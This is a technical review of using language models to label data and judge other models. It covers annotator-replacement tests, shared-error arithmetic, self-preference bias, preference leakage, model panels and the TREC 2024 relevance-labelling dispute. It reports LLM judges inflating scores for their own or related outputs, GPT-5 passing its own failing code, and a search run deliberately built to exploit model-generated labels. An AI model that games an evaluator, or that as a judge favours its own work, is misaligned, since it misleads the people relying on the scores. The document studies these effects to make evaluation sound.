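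Epsilon is an allowance for the time and money that a model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the model replaces experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. A model can therefore "beat" a person while being slightly worse, and the allowance is largest when that person is an expert. In their experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when epsilon was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. They accept other values if researchers can justify them, and suggest considering how much harm mistakes could do. For safety labels, that is a good reason to choose a small epsilon even if the experts are expensive.

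They tried the test on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and a small Mistral model. Llama and Mistral could not process images, so only the other four were tested on the two image tasks. The table gives the results for prompts without worked examples.

| Dataset | Task | People | Epsilon | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | name the relation between two associated words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
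| LGBTeen | assess emotional support that chatbots give queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | choose the better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | answer questions about how climate articles tell their story | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | label the sentiment of restaurant reviews on four aspects | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | rate machine-written summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
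| 10K Prompts | rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | give the star rating of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | score features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | describe abstract shapes in a few words | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

At least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. Two models also passed on SummEval when the prompt included four labelled examples, bringing the total to nine. No model passed with any prompt on MT-Bench, the task closest to what judge models do today. Of the 56 pairings of model and dataset in the table, 25 passed.

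Results for a whole dataset can hide large differences between the questions in it. On the skin images, every model passed the questions about colour, but they had trouble with shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. On four of the ten questions about emotional support, every model failed. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise testing each question separately.

Researchers who try many models and prompts should also be careful when reporting a pass. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the scoring of student answers on 103 criteria. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations did. With more than 50 attempts per criterion, some are likely to pass by luck, and the correction in step 5 accounts for the people compared but not for the combinations tried. Researchers should therefore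 test the best combination again on new items before relying on it.

### When each person labels only a few items

The test needs people who have each labelled a reasonable number of items, preferably the same ones, and many datasets don't have them. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated ten pairs of texts, which was far too few to test the model against any one person, so the winning rate was meaningless. The paper instead reported how often the model was at least as close to the other annotators as the person left out was.

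The version by Omar and colleagues avoids the problem by pooling all the annotators. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and compares the alpha of the mixed labels with the alpha of the all-human ones. It repeats this hundreds of times on resampled items to account for chance. The model passes if it is unlikely to increase the disagreement by more than 10%. Because this limit is a percentage of the human disagreement, it permits a smaller absolute increase when people agree closely.

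Omar and colleagues could check the result against known labels on one dataset, which consists of small photographs. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. That is encouraging, but the photographs show things like frogs and trucks, which are much easier to define than harm.

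Passing the test means little when people barely agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2.

### Agreement depends on the task

Omar and colleagues found that the dataset mattered most. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none did on datasets about persuasion, loneliness and hate speech. People agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness labels, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one label in three with a model's lowered alpha to between 0.18 and 0.61. On DICES-350, a set of safety ratings, alpha among people was only 0.20, and ten of the 11 models lowered it further.

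Mohammed and colleagues tested their four models by substituting each one for each human rater in turn. The raters, two experts and two non-experts, had decided which of 1,047 videos to keep, and their average AC1 was 0.59. All 16 substitutions lowered the panel's agreement by a statistically significant amount. The smallest drop was 0.04, when Qwen 3.6 replaced a non-expert, and the largest was 0.33, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced an expert. Adding a model as a fifth rater also lowered agreement, to 0.54 with Qwen 3.6 and to 0.38 with GPT-5.2.

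This standard is stricter than the tests above because it makes no allowance for cost. Adding one would have changed little. For a panel of four with this much disagreement, Omar and colleagues' default margin would permit a drop of about 0.03, and the smallest drop here was slightly larger. The human panel wasn't especially united either, as the two experts agreed less with each other (0.61) than one of them did with a non-expert (0.69).

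The software engineering results vary just as widely. The table shows the mean alpha between pairs for six of the ten tasks that Ahmed and colleagues studied, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Task | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
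| Is a summary of some code accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Is the summary concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Does a sentence state a cause? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Did a code change resolve a warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

These models are now old, and current ones may well do better on the last two tasks. The comparison between models in the last column is of more lasting interest. Ahmed and colleagues propose agreement between models as a first check that needs no human raters, since models that agree with each other on a task also tend to agree with people on it (the correlation was 0.65). Low agreement is a useful warning, because when two models disagree, at least one of them is often wrong. But high agreement is weak evidence that the models match people. On conciseness, the models agreed closely with each other and hardly at all with the human raters.

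For the same reason, Ahmed and colleagues warn against replacing more than one person per item. Two models on a panel of three would raise the panel's agreement just because they resemble each other, and someone who saw only the alpha would think the labels had improved.

In the study of TED talks, the models agreed with a senior researcher more than student annotators agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases. The students had a semester of training, and two of them labelled each talk. On sentences expressing emotion, pairs of students had an average alpha of 0.23, while the three models scored between 0.37 and 0.47 with the researcher. On sentences judging people, the students scored 0.19 and the models between 0.23 and 0.33. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither set of labels is reliable enough to train a classifier. The study had only one senior researcher, so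 the models' scores may partly reflect agreement with one person's reading of a difficult theory.

### What an average hides

Agreement is hardest to measure when a label is rare. On four of the political science tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the students' raw agreement was above 85% but their alpha was below 0.45. With only 100 texts per task, changing a single label could move alpha a lot, so a small random sample gives little information about a rare class.

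A model that misses every rare label can still pass the alternative annotator test. Suppose three people agree that 5 of 100 responses are harmful, and a model calls all 100 harmless. The model ties with each person on 95 items and loses on 5. That gap of 0.05 is small enough to pass with an epsilon of 0.1, so the model would get a perfect winning rate. Calderon and colleagues noticed this problem in the summary ratings, where people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source text. A model that always gave the top score would have passed. They suggest giving items with rare labels more weight. The test by Omar and colleagues uses alpha, so it would fail the model that calls everything harmless. A maintainer should still check directly how many of the harmful items a model finds.

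An average also mixes easy items with hard ones. Nakamura and colleagues held back one student's labels and divided the texts by whether the other two students agreed. In the better half of the tasks, the models matched the held-back student on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed, and on 66% where they didn't. These were yes-or-no questions, so when two students disagree, a third always matches exactly one of them, or 50% on average. The models did better than that, so the drop doesn't mean that they are worse than people at hard texts. But a dataset made up mostly of easy texts will have a high average even if the models rarely match people on the hard ones, and hard items are often what separates good systems from very good ones. A maintainer can report the two groups separately if several people labelled each item.

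#### Minority views

When people legitimately differ, a model can match them more closely on average yet represent them less well. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's answer, so it discards minority reactions just as a majority vote does.

Maintainers who keep the individual answers from a human vote can later recover the minority's view, but they can't do this when a model wrote the label, because no people voted. Asking several models, or the same model several times, doesn't replace the human votes. Studies described in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that the spread of models' answers only partly resembles human disagreement and differs from model to model. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that model judgements compress human disagreement. For emotions, *LLMs Capture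 Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title.

Models sometimes disagree with each other about safety. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several models' labels on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers labelled for safety, and each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the items. It cites earlier work in which people disagreed even more. So a maintainer who swaps one labelling model for another may change up to a fifth of the safety labels and still not see the range of views a group of people would give.

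Even a good test result can be a sign of this loss. In 49 of the 71 cases where a model passed with the default prompt, Omar and colleagues found that adding its labels raised the panel's agreement. This is an improvement if the task has one right answer, but if the aim is to record how people differ, it may mean that the model's labels obscure some of the differences. For tasks with that aim, they offer a stricter version of the test, which also fails a model that raises agreement by more than the margin.

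#### Newer systems' outputs

Evaluators usually check a labelling model on existing outputs, then use it to score systems released later. Its agreement with people can change on those systems even if it behaves the same way. Suppose a new chatbot gives harmful responses only 1% of the time instead of 5%. The labelling model from the first table still catches 40% of harmful responses and flags about 1% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it catches 4 of the 10 harmful ones and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. Raw agreement rises to 98.4%, but kappa falls to about 0.33, and most of the flags are now wrong.

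The labelling model may behave differently when a newer system writes longer answers or makes subtler mistakes than any in the earlier sample. Calderon and colleagues recommend running the test separately in each setting, correcting for multiple tests across all of them, and reporting the number of settings in which the model passed. They have no good answer for hundreds of settings, beyond suggesting that researchers might test a representative few. Following the recommendation for a benchmark that people use for years means collecting some new human labels whenever the outputs change noticeably.

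### What a pass permits

A model that passes one of these tests can replace one annotator from the group it was compared with, on similar items and under the same guidelines. If three people label each item, replacing one of them cuts the human effort by a third.

A pass does not justify replacing all the human annotators. Both tests measure how well the model's labels agree with people's, so they can't detect a mistake that people and the model share. Omar and colleagues describe this as a limit of every test that relies on human annotations. A pass also doesn't show that the labels will rank systems in the order that people would, or that the labelling model is independent of the systems it will help to score.

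The value of a pass also depends on the quality of the annotators, since a model could pass because it was compared with careless ones. Calderon and colleagues ask anyone who reports a result to describe the annotators and their training, report how well they agreed with each other, and explain the choice of epsilon, though papers often leave out such details about annotators. They also encourage researchers to publish the human labels, so that others can repeat the test with a different epsilon or a newer model.

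## How errors shared with the labelling model distort scores

A labelling model that passes an agreement test still gets some labels wrong. Those errors lower the tested system's score where the system answers correctly, and raise it where the system makes the same mistake as the labelling model.

### The shared-error formula

Take a task with two possible labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless". Let e_L be the share of items that the labelling model gets wrong, e_S the share that the tested system gets wrong, and e_LS the share that both get wrong. The system's answer matches the stored label in two situations:

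- Both are right. This happens on 1 − e_L − e_S + e_LS of the items. Subtracting the two error rates removes the jointly wrong items twice, so the last term puts them back once.
- Both are wrong. This happens on e_LS of the items. With only two labels, two wrong answers are always the same answer.

Adding the two gives the formula:

measured score = 1 − e_L − e_S + 2e_LS

The system's true accuracy is 1 − e_S, so the measured score is off by 2e_LS − e_L. The score is too high if the system repeats more than half of the labelling model's errors, and too low if it repeats fewer.

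Suppose the labelling model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items.

| | Items wrong | Of these, also wrong in the labels | True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 8 | 92.0% | 83.6% |
| System B | 150 | 80 | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Perfect system | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Copy of the labelling model | 100 | 100 | 90.0% | 100% |

System B makes nearly twice as many mistakes as system A but scores 7.4 points higher. It also scores higher than a system that makes no mistakes.

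System A's 8 shared errors are the number expected by chance, since the labelling model is wrong on 10% of all items and 10% of 80 is 8. If system B's errors were also independent of the labelling model's, it would share 15 of them and score 78.0%. The order would still be right, though the gap would shrink from 7 points to 5.6. So shared errors can reverse a ranking when independent ones would only narrow the gap. The reversal would happen with fewer than 80 shared errors, because each one raises a system's score by two items. System B overtakes system A once it shares 36 more errors than A does.

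With more than two labels, both models can be wrong but give different answers, so the undeserved point is given only when their wrong answers match. If they match on 60% of the items that both models get wrong, the 2 in the formula becomes 1.6. For questions about people's reactions, a wrong answer is one that differs from what the people concerned would have said.

### The ceiling set by the labels

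The last row of the table illustrates Soboroff's argument that no system can measurably outperform whoever writes the labels. For search systems, the usual measures give a perfect score to a ranking that puts every document labelled relevant ahead of all the others, so no ranking can score higher than one built directly from the labels.

Soboroff also predicts that a new, better model will score below the old one. This follows from the formula when the old system is the labelling model or a close relative, but not in general. A new system that is wrong on 50 items, and shares 5 of those errors with the labelling model, would score 86.0%, still above system A. The ceiling matters most when the tested systems are about as accurate as the labelling model, or better.

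Human labels also set a ceiling on measured performance, as Soboroff points out. Correcting the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, raised the scores of eight models by 7–10 points on average, and by 30–40 points on the faulty items, according to *HLE-Verified* (2026). *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a similar correction to a test of which meaning a word has in a sentence. Of GPT-5.5's answers to the 211 items whose labels changed, 190 went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. When the leading systems are within a point of each other, a few per cent of wrong labels can decide their order. A labelling model can be a relative or a component of a tested system, but a human labeller can't, so a system is less likely to repeat a human labeller's particular mistakes unless it has trained on the key.

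Soboroff allows one exception, for labelling models that have learned from human relevance judgements on the test topics. Such a model has information that the tested systems lack, so its labels can still measure them, although later systems could overtake it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

How realistic system B is depends on how often real models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used published answers from two leaderboards. On the first, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the two models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. On the second, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options,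 the figures were 60% and 33%. Part of the excess probably comes from the questions, since a well-written wrong option tempts people as well, but a mistake shared with the labelling model earns an undeserved point whatever its cause.

Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors. So did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and other known similarities. Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as the answer key. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the one used as the key, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of stronger ones, much as the formula predicts.

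Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are. It is called CAPA and has the same form as Cohen's kappa, except that chance agreement depends on how accurate the two models are:

similarity = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed agreement, calculated from the probability each model gives to each option. E is the agreement expected from two models whose errors are independent. If *a* and *b* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has *k* options, then E = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1).

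When only final answers are available, *a* and *b* are the two accuracies. For system B and the labelling model above, O is 0.91 and E is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, so their similarity is 0.59. For system A, O and E are both 0.836, so its similarity to the labelling model is 0. Calculating E requires the true accuracies, so a maintainer needs trusted labels for at least a sample of items.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to nine judge models. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation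 was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%. The study also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

#### Newer models

Those models are old now, but 2026 studies point the same way. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models that were right 66% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the three stronger models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation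 of 0.60.

Errors in the answer key could produce some of this correlation, because a wrong label makes every model that answers correctly look wrong on the same pair. The effect is large for accurate models. If two judges make independent mistakes on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are wrong, each judge will seem to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46. The 400 pairs came from the second version of RewardBench, which another researcher avoided because models had supplied the labels for several of its categories. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed their result, but they give figures only for open-weight judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect. The value of 0.56 may therefore be too high.

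Other studies suggest that wrong labels are not the main reason models' errors correlate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those answers changed the models' average error by only about 5%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39.

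Using a labelling model from a different company helps little. In Kohli's study, correlations were only about 0.05 higher for pairs of models from the same family than for other pairs, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation among frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

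### Judges and their own answers

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own answers higher than they deserve. This is hard to distinguish from accurate scoring, because a strong model's answers are often better than the others it rates.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a test that code must pass. Twelve models graded their own and one another's outputs, one requirement at a time. The researchers looked only at requirements that an output had failed, and compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and the related open-weight model GPT-oss-120B was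 six times as likely. For the other ten judges, the ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2. On the instruction-following test, only two judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, at 97%, so its ratio of 20 may come from very few mistakes about other models' code. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, self-preference still shifted final scores by up to 10 points across all the judges. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of models did.

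This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognise its own work. If a model misreads a requirement, it may write code that breaks the requirement and then misread it again when grading. Or it may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and pick its own wrong one about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They took questions the judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge picks the replacement as often as its own answer, it isn't favouring itself.

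Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. The judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. This result may not carry over to strong judges. Most of the models were small or old, and in the Qwen 2.5 series the remaining bias was about zero for the three smallest models but reached 12 percentage points for the largest.

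*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise, and every model then rated all the choices. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher marks on average. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's choices, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But they measured quality using the same ten models' ratings, so this control can't detect a preference that all ten share.

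In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges the source of each choice, sometimes falsely. Judges scored choices described as their own 0.3–0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than choices attributed to another model, regardless of the actual source. Hiding the source prevents this bias and requires no extra resources, but it doesn't address mistakes that the judge and the tested system share.

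### Models trained on the judge's outputs

Developers often train a new model on an older model's answers. If the older model then acts as judge, it may favour the new one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the trained copies against each other in pairs.

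The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate under both teachers. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and the win rate under GPT-4o is 10 points higher, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. It shows that the judges lean in different directions, but not which is closer to human opinion.

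For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, but about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The GPT-4o and Gemini pair also showed how the effect weakens with distance:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One had trained on the other's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
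| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could identify which student wrote each answer with 82% accuracy. Much of the effect seems to come from style. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

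Li and colleagues studied judges rather than stored labels, but a student that has learned its teacher's mistakes would also match labels that the teacher wrote. It is hard to rule out that a model learned from the labelling model, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. Of the remedies Li and colleagues tried, adjusting the judge's scores using a held-out set worked best, cutting their measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

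### When a panel of models helps

Having several models vote on each label does not remove the mistakes that most of them share, as is also true of a human vote. In the formula, the panel counts as a single labelling model, with its own error rate and its own overlap with each tested system. Suppose a panel reduces the labelling errors from 100 to 60, of which system A shares 5 and system B shares 55. System A now scores 87.0% and system B 90.0%, so the gap has narrowed but B, the worse system, still leads.

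A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the panel is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Kohli's nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, are equivalent to about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

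On one dataset, Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for its best member. On two others, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But the average member scored only 67.5% on the first dataset, and finding the best one takes human labels, so a panel is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model to trust. The panel's vote was right on only 63% of the items where any member dissented, so a maintainer could send those items to people first.

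A panel gains most from members that fail on different items. Hossain and colleagues added five weak open-weight judges to six frontier ones, which doubled the estimated number of independent voters from 1.9 to 3.8. The added variety helped more on the safety pairs, where the frontier judges were often wrong. The mixed panel's vote was right on 71.3% of those pairs, against 67.3% for the frontier judges alone. On the RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better by themselves (93.3%) than the mixed panel (91.5%).

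A vote among models cannot give the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. These figures are rough because there were so few shared failures, but they suggest that pairwise correlations underestimate how often a whole panel will fail together.

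Panels can also reduce the effect of one member's self-preference. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### Do reference errors affect all systems equally?

Benchmark builders sometimes argue that wrong labels don't affect comparisons between models. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, had GPT-5 Mini write 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers. They tested seven models on more than 5,000 of these, and three judges compared each response with the reference and scored it from 1 to 5. GPT-5 came first with 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30. They respond to worries about circularity by saying that errors in the references "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings".

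The error in a score is 2e_LS − e_L, and only e_LS varies between systems. The defence works if every system shares the same number of errors with the references, or if the systems' errors are independent of the references' errors and most references are right. Neither is a safe assumption here, because the top-ranked system comes from the same company and series as the model that wrote the references. One of the judges, GPT-4.1 Mini, is also from OpenAI.

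*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) gives direct evidence that label errors can affect systems unequally. On items an audit had flagged as mislabelled, one model that scores other models' answers agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, while its peers agreed with them 38% of the time. In a two-label test with 5% wrong labels, that difference would change the gap between their scores by 4 points.

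GPT-5 may still be the best of the seven. Shared errors could explain its lead only if enough of the references are wrong. Suppose a response scores 5 if it repeats a wrong reference and 2 if it contradicts one. To account for its lead of 0.17 over Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 would then need to share errors with the references on about 6% more of the items than Claude Sonnet 4 does. Naser and colleagues say that at most 1.7% of the references are badly wrong, which would be too few to explain the lead.

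They reached that limit by counting items on which the three strongest models scored 3 or less, reasoning that good models would contradict a wrong reference and lose points. But if all three models repeat the reference's error, they score high and the check misses it. If an item counts only when all three score low, the check also misses wrong references that GPT-5 repeats and the other two contradict, and those errors would favour GPT-5. The share of wrong references could therefore exceed 1.7%, and the check is weakest for the errors that could change the ranking.

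Naser and colleagues plan to add an expert-verified subset. For a benchmark like this, the subset should be a random sample with blind labels, so that anyone can count each system's shared errors. It needn't be very large to expose a serious problem. In the example with systems A and B, 300 random items would contain about 2 of A's shared errors and 24 of B's. Evaluators could also use the same labels to correct the scores statistically.

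## Testing an evaluation for circularity: the case of search ranking

A maintainer who suspects circularity can test for it by building a system that contains the labelling model and measuring how much its score rises. Search researchers ran nearly all of this test during a dispute over NIST's 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC).

### How TREC labels search results

TREC's organisers publish a collection of documents and a list of queries, called topics. Each team runs its search system on every topic and submits the ranked results, called a run. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 track on search for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. The track had about 113.5 million short web passages and 301 topics taken from recent Bing searches, and 19 teams submitted 77 runs.

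Nobody can read that many passages, so the organisers pool the results. For each topic, they collect the top 20 passages from every run and remove duplicates. An assessor then grades each passage in the pool from 0 to 3. A passage gets a 0 if it is unrelated to the query and a 1 if it is related but answers no part of it. It gets a 2 if it contains at least a partial answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material, and a 3 if it is devoted to the query and answers at least part of it. In 2024, the pools that people judged entirely by hand averaged 332 passages.

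Passages outside the pool get no grade, and evaluators usually count them as irrelevant. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes older collections less useful for testing new kinds of search system, which often return passages that nobody judged. One of the better arguments for using a model is that it could grade those passages in minutes.

The main score in the dispute is nDCG@20. It is the sum of the grades of a run's first 20 passages, with more weight given to those near the top, divided by the same sum for the best possible ordering, so a perfect ordering scores 1. A run's overall score is its average over all topics.

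### Kendall's tau

To compare human labels with model labels, search researchers usually score every run under both and check whether the two rankings of runs agree. Kendall's tau measures this by looking at every possible pair of systems:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose human labels rank five systems A, B, C, D, E, and model labels rank them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten pairs of systems, eight are in the same order in both rankings and two (A and B, D and E) are reversed, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, and completely reversed ones give −1. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.89 means that the two rankings order 5.5% of pairs differently. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) follows a convention from the search researcher Ellen Voorhees, which treats rankings with a tau of 0.9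 or more as equivalent and those below 0.8 as noticeably different.

Tau gives every pair of systems the same weight, so swapping the two best systems lowers tau by as much as swapping the two worst. Very unequal systems are easy to order correctly. Adding a few poor systems to the comparison can therefore raise tau even though the labels are no better at distinguishing good systems.

### The dispute over TREC 2024

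Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA, an open-source tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade passages on the same four-grade scale as NIST's assessors. It reproduces a method that Microsoft developed for Bing. The assessors judged the pools for 27 topics by hand without seeing any model output, and UMBRELA graded the same pools. When the runs were ranked by each set of grades, tau between the two rankings was 0.89 for nDCG@20, and 0.93 and 0.94 for two measures that cover the first 100 passages.

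Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace fully manual ones for measuring a run's average performance. Soboroff, who argued against model relevance judgements in the same year, was a co-author. The team also reported results that limit this conclusion. Tau averaged only 0.55 within a single topic, and tau for average scores fell to 0.77 when they used random sets of nine topics instead of all 27. UMBRELA also graded more generously than the assessors. Among the passages it gave a 3, the assessors gave a 3 to 263 and a 2 to 384. In at least one disagreement, though, the assessor was wrong. For a query about high cancer rates "on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, and UMBRELA gave it a 0.

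Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. In a 2023 study, they and their coauthors had found a tau of 0.86 between human and model labels on older TREC data but still advised against replacing people. They objected that a high tau over all runs shows little about the best ones, which matter most to researchers trying to beat the state of the art. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, which means that roughly a quarter of the pairs were ordered differently under the two sets of labels. The system that ranked first under UMBRELA's labels was fifth under human labels, and the one that ranked first under human labels was sixth under UMBRELA's.

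The low figure for the top 20 doesn't by itself show that the model labels are worse than human ones. Leading systems have similar scores, so small differences in labelling can easily change their order, especially with only 27 topics. A second group of assessors would also have reversed some of those pairs. Nobody knows how many, because NIST didn't have the budget or time for a second assessor to judge the same topics. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise, but argue that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to replace human labels.

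They also had evidence that is much harder to explain as noise. Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had submitted a run, uwc1, designed to exploit model labels. The team pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them. It then had GPT-4o compare the best ones in pairs, and ranked the documents mainly by the results. The run placed fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels. The team had used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, so keeping the exact prompt secret would not have prevented this.

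### When every system uses the labelling model

Someone can exploit the labels without bad intentions. The same team's run uwc2 used a model to re-rank the organisers' baseline, which is an ordinary way to improve a search system. Re-ranking moved the baseline from ninth place to fourth under human labels, and from seventh to third under UMBRELA's.

Clarke and Dietz therefore simulated what would happen if everyone did this with the labelling model itself. They sorted the passages in each submitted run by the grades UMBRELA had already given them, keeping the original order among ties. This consistently improved the systems under human labels, so developers have a good reason to do it. They then scored the re-ranked systems with the same UMBRELA grades and compared the resulting ranking with the human one.

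| Systems compared | Tau, original systems | Tau, re-ranked with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 of 75 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

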